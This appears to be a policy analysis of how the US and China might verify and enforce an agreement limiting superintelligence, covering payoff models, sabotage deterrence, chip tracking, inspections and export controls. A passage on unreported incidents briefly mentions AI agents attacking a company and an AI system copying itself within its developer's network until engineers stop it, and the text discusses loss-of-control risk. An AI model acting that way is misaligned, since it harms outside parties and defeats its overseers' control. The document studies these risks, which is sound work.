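Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Their "pause" is also mild, because someone still wins safely at the end of it. This suits the leader, but a follower would probably prefer a permanent halt for both states, since it would not then be waiting for its rival to win.

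One argument is that fear of losing control of AI is rising, which would bring a pause closer. But most of the evidence offered for this is Western (open letters, American polls, President Biden's now-revoked executive order and new safety institutes), so it reveals little about Beijing's view.

### How sure a state has to be of its rival

In a stag hunt, a state's decision depends on how likely it thinks the other is to comply. If it puts that probability at b, it does at least as well by complying when

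b ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With R = 8, T = 6, P = 4 and S = 0, it has to be at least two-thirds sure.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a much lower level of confidence could be enough. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a weapon that powerful would also be a mortal danger to its maker if it escaped control, and that a rival might go to war to prevent its completion. Even if neither happened, whoever controlled the system could overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that both states should prefer that nobody build it.

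In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their argument works only if the racing state gets the 2, although their table, read in the usual order, gives it to the state that holds back. By the formula above, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that an agreement might not need enforcement.

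That conclusion depends heavily on setting S, the payoff for complying while the rival cheats, at 0. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a race is dangerous, but so is being the only one to stay out, because a state that holds back while its rival builds it could lose its independence. If S is −100 instead, the state needs to be 93 per cent sure that its rival will comply. A defender of that conclusion could reply that a race would be nearly as disastrous as losing one, since it could end in war or loss of control. If P, the payoff when both sides race, is also lowered, to −80, the figure is 71 per cent, which is still a lot to ask of two governments with so little reason to trust each other.

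In another of their examples, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build it, although they know it could kill everyone. If good inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 per cent, they would hold back. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

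Inspections can reveal military and commercial secrets, which lowers R for both sides. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable because a superintelligence project would stand apart from ordinary civilian AI. That seems less likely now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the crucial role that AI coding agents already play in building AI. An inspector looking for a forbidden project might therefore have to examine the tools and data centres that a company uses for its everyday business.

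### Threatening sabotage

A state can also try to make sure that cheating fails. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The idea is that no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, if that failed, physically damage its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

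Unlike a ban on chip sales, this threat works in both directions, because China can plan to attack American data centres too.

Suppose that a state that cheats and is sabotaged gets P instead of T. The threat of sabotage then deters cheating if the attack would succeed with a probability of at least (T − R)/(T − P). With the invented values used earlier, that probability is 33 per cent when T is 10 and 89 per cent when T is 40. Sabotage would therefore have to be most reliable against a bid for total dominance, which is the situation MAIM is meant for.

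Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects probably would not be a very reliable way to secure compliance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr finds the idea useful but the basic threat not credible, because neither country could do enough damage without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks may delay a project by only a few months, and bombing data centres could start a war. A state might also attack on bad intelligence, and a government would have less reason to comply if complying did not protect it from sabotage.

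The threat might also be carried out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Sabotage in this model is the ordinary result of rivalry and prevents nothing. Root then adds sudden breakthroughs in weaponry, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. Each of these makes the competition worse, even repetition, which helps states cooperate in simpler models. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the growing risk of accidents, misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.

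### Governments are not single actors

All these models treat a country as one person with one set of payoffs, but the people who decide may gain or lose something quite different from what their country does. A president with two years left in office may care little about an agreement's value in ten years. If d is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the other side has to catch the cheat within four years instead of ten when T is 10. When T is 40, catching it after a year is no longer soon enough. Roussel and colleagues mention American elections as a reason short-term politics could override the national interest.

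Personal motives could matter too. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might accept a risk that would be unreasonable for the country.

China might break an agreement even if its central government wanted to comply. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid the most powerful AI for 20 years and rely on national regulators that are independent of politics. Chinese regulators lack that independence because they answer to the Communist Party and come under pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. A leading AI company also brings its city investment and prestige, so local officials could be tempted to delay inspections or make the results look better.

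During China's campaign for cleaner air between 2013 and 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting pollution, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. This suggests that the central government can enforce a rule when it cares enough about it, and that an AI treaty should not depend on independent regulators. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model, because international inspectors work there alongside competent state agencies that are not independent of the Party.

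The threat of losing chips cannot deter a breach that Beijing doesn't know about, though it might encourage Beijing to look harder for such breaches.

The plan also deals with the risk that a government will break the treaty only in a later phase, once the system is in place. By then China's own chips may have improved so much that the penalty F has shrunk while T has stayed the same. China could then have good reason to break an agreement it had good reason to keep when it signed, even if its leader and intentions had not changed.

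### When the two sides see different dangers

The models also mostly assume that both states see the same risk. Suppose American officials put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Chinese officials put it at 5 per cent. With T = 40 and a catastrophe reducing a state's payoff by 200, cheating while the other state complies is worth 0 to the United States, which would rather comply and get 8. Cheating is worth 30 to China. If the Americans know this, they will expect China to cheat and may decide to race as well, despite their fear. Raising American fears further would not save the agreement, because it fails as a result of China's lower estimate of the risk.

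Neither government can easily tell how likely the other thinks a loss of control is. Xi has mentioned the risk in a speech, according to the LessWrong post, but that does not show whether he thinks the chance is one in five or one in a thousand. Each government also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, whether or not it believes in it, because doing so might persuade its rival to slow down. Each can judge the other's evidence more easily than its sincerity, which is one more reason for joint research on the risks.

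### If a lead cannot be reversed

The threat to end an agreement deters cheating only if a state that cheats would still have something to fear afterwards. A state that gained permanent dominance by cheating would not care that the agreement was over.

In the mildest case above, with T at 10 and d at 0.9, an agreement could survive ten years of undetected cheating. Complying for ever is worth 80, while cheating for one year and then getting P for ever is worth 46. But if the year of cheating also brings a more than roughly 10.5 per cent chance of a decisive lead, worth 40 a year from then on, cheating is the better choice, even though the other side would catch it after one year.

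Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a version of their model where the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI is far off, the rewards along the way matter most, and the countries can keep each other careful by threatening to race, as long as they do better when both are careful than when both race. If AGI is near, the final prize matters more and the threat no longer deters them. They add that punishment can work only if a country can tell that its rival has stopped cooperating.

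The timing of AGI matters a great deal in a simpler version, in which each country picks one pace and keeps it. With the same invented values as before and a shared cost of 10, the gain from speeding up alone exceeds the cost by 6. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, staying careful is worthwhile if a country earns at least about 0.3 more per round than it would by going fast. At 50 per cent, it needs to earn 6 more, about 19 times as much. In practice, a faster developer would probably earn more from its products before AGI arrived, so this condition would be difficult to meet even when AGI was far away.

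Analysts still disagree about whether any lead in AI would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. It would have to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a perfect missile defence, and the other side could take countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters. If the sceptics are right, the loser of the race could still defend itself and retaliate. T would then be lower, S would be less bad, and the game would continue after one side pulled ahead.

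But a government acts on what it believes about its rival's lead, and that belief may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead and by how much. One of them might break an agreement, or attack, to prevent a decisive lead that its rival was not close to gaining.

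They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, Chinese leaders probably do not think that the first superintelligence would decide everything, and cheating is worth less to them than many Americans assume. An agreement made while this is still true could work with slower inspections and smaller penalties than one made later. If the United States openly declared a race, Chinese leaders would probably change their minds.

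## Whether a breach would be seen in time

Export controls, sanctions and shared interests can secure compliance only if each government can find out what the other is doing. The United States cannot punish China for breaking a rule until it has established that China broke it. A government that fears an AI disaster may still cheat if it suspects its rival of cheating in secret. Each government also has to detect cheating quickly, since the more a state could gain by cheating, the less time its rival has to catch it.

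A government may know about a breach long before it can convince anyone else. American officials confronted Russia in 2013 over a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and accused it publicly the next year. The NATO allies did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. If an accusation about AI training took five years to win support, a ten-month training run would have finished long before. Baker and colleagues point to a partial remedy from nuclear inspections, where a refusal to cooperate counts as a breach. The accuser can then establish a breach by showing that the other state kept inspectors out of a building, without having to prove what was inside.

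### Registering chips and checking where they are

Most proposals start with chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight plans for policing AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think governments could already follow every new advanced chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort.

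A registry shows who received a chip, but not where it is now. To check its location, a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Its operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. For example, a device in Singapore with a copy of the key could answer for a chip in Shanghai.

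Even a genuine reply locates the chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the check cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also doesn't show who is renting the chip or what it is computing, and these same limits mean that it reveals little confidential information.

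Nvidia already offers a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it runs on the customer's servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia. It can cryptographically confirm the identity of only the two newest generations of chips, which leaves out the H200. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly one in 200 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten take that worldwide total from the research organisation Epoch AI.

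### Visiting declared sites

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit a data centre, check the number of chips against the official declaration, and install cameras to detect any chips being removed. This requires no new technology, but it lets a rival's officials walk around a sensitive building and learn how many chips it holds and how they are connected.

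Counting chips does not show what they are used for, but limiting the connections between them can rule out some uses. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with very slow connections between the groups. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train one model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, and it would require only minor modifications to existing technology. However, the company could no longer use that data centre for large training runs, even those the agreement allowed.

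### Searching for hidden sites

Visits do not help with an undeclared data centre. Existing satellites can be used to look for one without the other state's permission, but they reveal little beyond the outside of a building, so the search depends mainly on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an experimental program for finding data centres in satellite images, which detected all of those above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

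Whether satellites are good enough depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach two possible limits, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed.

| H100s at the site | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
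| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 290 days | 80 years |

Performing 10²⁶ operations within a year would require a site about as large as those that satellites can usually find. A violator could perform 10²⁴ operations within a month at a much smaller site.

If a state disguised its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that some with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would stay hidden, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records may help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and a state that was cheating could generate its own power. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and in China the state owns the main grid companies.

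A state could also hide a large training run by splitting it among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together, so they trust chip tracking more than searches for data centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking is more dependable, but it cannot replace searching for data centres, because a state may already have hidden chips when it signs an agreement.

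### Auditing the computing work

Once inspectors know where a company's chips are, they can ask it to declare what it ran on them and when. They then rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same results. Power meters, or devices that read the data passing between chips, can provide a further check. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained chip time is enough to hide a forbidden run.

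If the limit is low, the records of chip use have to be almost complete. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At the speed assumed in the table, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so to rule out such a run the company would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the month's chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would occupy the whole site for nearly ten months and be much harder to hide in the records.

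An audit reveals the most about what chips are doing, but it puts the most valuable secrets at risk, because the inspectors need the company's code and data to rerun its work. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get round both the chips' own security features and attached devices until that research makes substantial progress.

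Monitoring also has to start before a prohibited training run does, because chips keep no residue of past training comparable to what plutonium separation leaves in a plant. In 1992 international inspectors analysed samples from a North Korean plant and found that it had separated plutonium more often than the government had declared.

### Asking the people involved

A secret training project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it or give it away in an interview. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing and interviews could be the first verification methods ready, because they have been used before and need no new technology. They can also reveal any kind of breach, including a hidden site. Their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. Intelligence services can recruit sources without the other state's consent,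 but other governments may find the evidence from those sources difficult to check.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that insiders can reveal a breach, but that this may take years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. This was 14 years after the convention that prohibited it came into force.

Rewards might bring witnesses forward sooner. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution as a spy, and would find it hard to rely on a promise of protection from Beijing. Both governments would also worry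 that a witness might reveal much more than the agreement required. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower programmes to be narrow and to keep their reports out of public view.

### Why the estimates differ

Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident than the other researchers about chips in declared data centres. They judge that inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns would be technically sufficient to prevent violations there, largely because their plan includes cutting the power to a data centre if doubts remain. Cutting the power would stop a forbidden run, but also all the permitted work. They do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

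Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, take on the harder task of catching a powerful state that is trying to cheat, while also letting permitted work continue and keeping secrets safe. Their more cautious estimates are therefore a better guide to what Washington and Beijing could accept. On those estimates, the two governments could start with inspections, interviews and their own intelligence, but could not yet rely on technical checks of what each chip was computing.

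### Rules that leave less to see

All these methods work best against projects that use a lot of computing power. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for months. A ban on certain kinds of research would be much harder to check, because a small team might test a dangerous idea on a few dozen chips in an ordinary office building. Inspectors might learn of it only from someone on the team.

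Large projects can also become small ones as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 hidden chips today will need about 100 in a little over four years, or in two years if it falls tenfold each year. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger, and satellites would be less and less useful. In a related criticism of American policy, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have adapted to scarce hardware by making their methods more efficient.

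An unreported incident may leave no evidence outside the developer. If an AI system attacks a foreign company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim can report the attack. But if a system copies itself within its developer's network and engineers stop it, the only evidence may be the developer's logs and its staff's memories. The government may not know about the incident either, in which case it cannot report it.

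A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is harder still to check. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a program decides when to launch it, and a state could change the software in minutes once inspectors had left. Neither country would let the other examine its nuclear command system closely enough to find out, since the same knowledge could help an enemy disable it. But a government has little to gain by breaking this promise. It could gain far more from forbidden research, which is also hard to detect.

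### Chips outside any registry

A new registry would start with gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest could also be traced, leaving around a million unaccounted for. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, and most may have nothing to do with a secret project. But one per cent of that million would be enough for the 290-day run in the table.

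Smuggling adds to the problem. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, reporters found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the servers' manufacturer confirmed that it had first shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. A registry that recorded only the first buyer would still list those chips as being in Malaysia.

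Chips made in China would not enter an American registry. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor, so Beijing would have to open its chip factories to outsiders or close them. Opening them would reveal how many chips China can make and how many of them work. Washington would like those figures because they would show how effective its export controls were. China might therefore refuse to disclose its output even if it did not intend to break a limit on training.

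Under any agreement, each side would first have to declare the chips it already had. The other side could check this declaration against factory records, purchases and electricity use, but a state that left out 10,000 chips might never have to account for them.

### The Chip Security Act and Beijing's suspicions

The United States is close to requiring checks on exported chips by law. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not become law as of 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a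 defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. In the committee's version, this could be a location signal or a periodic audit at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in advance. The department would have a year to introduce the requirement, so the deadline would be December 2027 if the bill passes this month. Stronger security features might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed.

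In March the industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, but it did not say when.

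Beijing has been suspicious of such tracking since at least July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

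This makes it awkward to reuse the same checks for a safety agreement. Rehman points out that the Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and argues for making this mandatory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. The records would help Washington estimate how many American chips China might have obtained, but Beijing would learn nothing from them about the far larger number of chips inside the United States. Chinese officials would also have to accept, as a safety measure, a system that Washington had built to keep chips away from them. By the time the two governments negotiated, smugglers might have spent years learning how to feed that system false information.

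China would have more reason to accept checks that covered both countries equally and did not depend on an American company's software. Baker and colleagues discuss separate monitoring devices that both sides would examine before attaching them to AI chips, so that neither had to trust the chips' manufacturer. The same devices could monitor Huawei's chips in China and Nvidia's in the United States. Each government would then have to let its rival's engineers install equipment in its most valuable data centres.

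## How much the chip restrictions cost China

A threat to withhold chips can make China keep a safety rule only if losing the chips would harm it. The United States has restricted China's supply since October 2022, so there is now some evidence of how much harm this does. The restrictions could slow Chinese AI but still give Washington little leverage if Beijing would rather wait for Huawei's chips than make concessions to get Nvidia's. Any current shortage may also end before an AI agreement needs to be enforced.

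### The rules since 2022

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | Covered slightly weaker chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, and put over 140 more names on the Entity List |
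| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licences, tiers of countries and a control on model weights; announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20; agreed in July to let sales resume |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule |

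The controls were at first plainly meant to deny China advanced chip technology. Shortly before the 2022 controls, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*.

The first rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with a test of performance density that covered the H800. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from shipping chips through them to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher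 Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the company used chips that Nvidia had been free to sell.

The exception of January 2026 applies only to shipments from the United States to users inside China or Macau, and only to models already on sale in the United States at the time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, a Chinese company that wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faces presumed refusal. This is a disadvantage for a government that wants to be able to withdraw computing power after a breach, because chips in Shanghai would be hard to recover, while the Malaysian authorities could disconnect chips in Johor.

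### The remote access rule

Once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, many rented them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

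The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS released the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. The limit covers companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate, as well as those from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s. If chips in several buildings share work over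 a network, their totals count together.

The limit still allows modest projects. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 757 H100s could perform the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in just under four months. They would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, which is too slow for a company trying to match the best American models.

Most of the work of enforcing the rule falls on data centres and their suppliers:

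- A data centre that was already above the limit has to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".
- One that is below the limit needs a licence before it goes above, even if it installed its chips long ago.
- Data centres have to find out who owns or controls their customers and show the results to their chip suppliers. If a data centre can't or won't do so, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt.
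- Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the buyer about the limit and keep a record of having done so.

The rule also covers indirect access. A Singaporean firm that rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company would count towards the limit, even though no Chinese company was the data centre's customer. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest purchases to a shop's customers, but not systems that also write text or make images.

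A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, now requires suppliers to get a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment to BIS. Officials will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how much it helps BIS with enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved recipients. The commerce secretary can name more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

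BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, require new licences or downgrade their status in the export rules, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It could put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them. These penalties resemble the trade barriers in the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, but they would punish countries for letting chips reach China rather than for failing to regulate their own AI.

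BIS goes further, claiming that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of this trade. That rule restricts exports "for an entity" based in China, which BIS now reads as covering exports to a data centre outside China where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It is asking companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and they contradict BIS's earlier advice.

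The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so under it a Chinese company can still rent any amount of computing power there. BIS also removed the only American export control written specifically for model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. That control would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Removing it changes little for now, because the US government never enforced it and companies guard these weights closely anyway. But if the government wanted to offer or withhold models, as O'Keefe suggests, it would first have to write a new rule.

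### Signs that the restrictions slow China

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese executives, who have little to gain by telling American officials that the controls work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said American companies could devote enormous computing power to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers.

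Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, was more optimistic. He told the People's Daily in June 2025 that Huawei's chips were a generation behind America's but that connecting many of them could make up the difference. This works for some tasks but uses more electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, because the chips needed more energy for the same work. The newspaper had earlier reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's for training.

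Estimates of total computing power show China well behind the United States, but they differ on the ratio. Epoch AI catalogued about 500 large AI computer systems and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their computing power and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason to keep their systems out of it. IFP estimates the ratio at about ten to one.

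Export controls do not explain all of that gap, because American companies also spend far more. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, a record for a private Chinese company but less than Amazon alone was planning to spend that year. With unrestricted access to chips, China would probably still have less computing power than the United States, but the gap would be smaller.

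Huawei's output is a more direct measure of what China can do without foreign suppliers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of the 16-bit speed of an H200, so these chips would equal about 480,000 H200s if Huawei meets its plan.

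Even these figures may overstate what China can make by itself. In 2025 CSIS reported, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than two million TSMC-made processor dies through other companies. Each 910C contains two dies, so these were enough for about a million chips before losses in assembly. Huawei also relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese buyers had stockpiled before the controls of December 2024. Once these stocks run out, its output will depend on how quickly the Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT can make good processors and memory in large numbers.

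### Smuggled and rented chips

China also gets smuggled chips, which official statistics don't record. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so CNAS had to rely on reports about particular smugglers, sellers and deals.

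Other evidence makes the lowest figures seem unlikely. The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20. That would buy about 32,000 H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The true number of chips was probably lower, because many were the more expensive B200s, but each B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100. By contrast, the $160 million of H100s and H200s in a smuggling case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025 would come to about 5,000 chips at the same price.

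If CNAS's middle estimate is right, smugglers brought almost as many chips into China in 2024 as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and most of the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's. But smuggling is unreliable, and buyers pay a premium, don't get normal support from Nvidia, and can't easily order the tens of thousands of matching chips that a large training run needs.

Renting chips abroad is easier, and Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Washington does not allow the sale of these chips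 to China. DePue made the claim in a post on X, so it needs better confirmation, but companies with customers in China could have obtained such chips by renting them abroad.

Chinese buyers value this access. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they were trying to reserve space in foreign data centres shortly before the November rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, which it denies, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years for data centres in Malaysia. At the same price of $31,000 per chip, that would be about 150,000 chips.

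The November rule could significantly reduce China's computing power if companies obey it. If rented chips make up a quarter of that power and IFP's ratio of ten to one includes them, losing them all would raise the ratio to about thirteen to one. China will keep access to some of them, since the rule exempts small users and recommendation systems, and BIS may grant licences.

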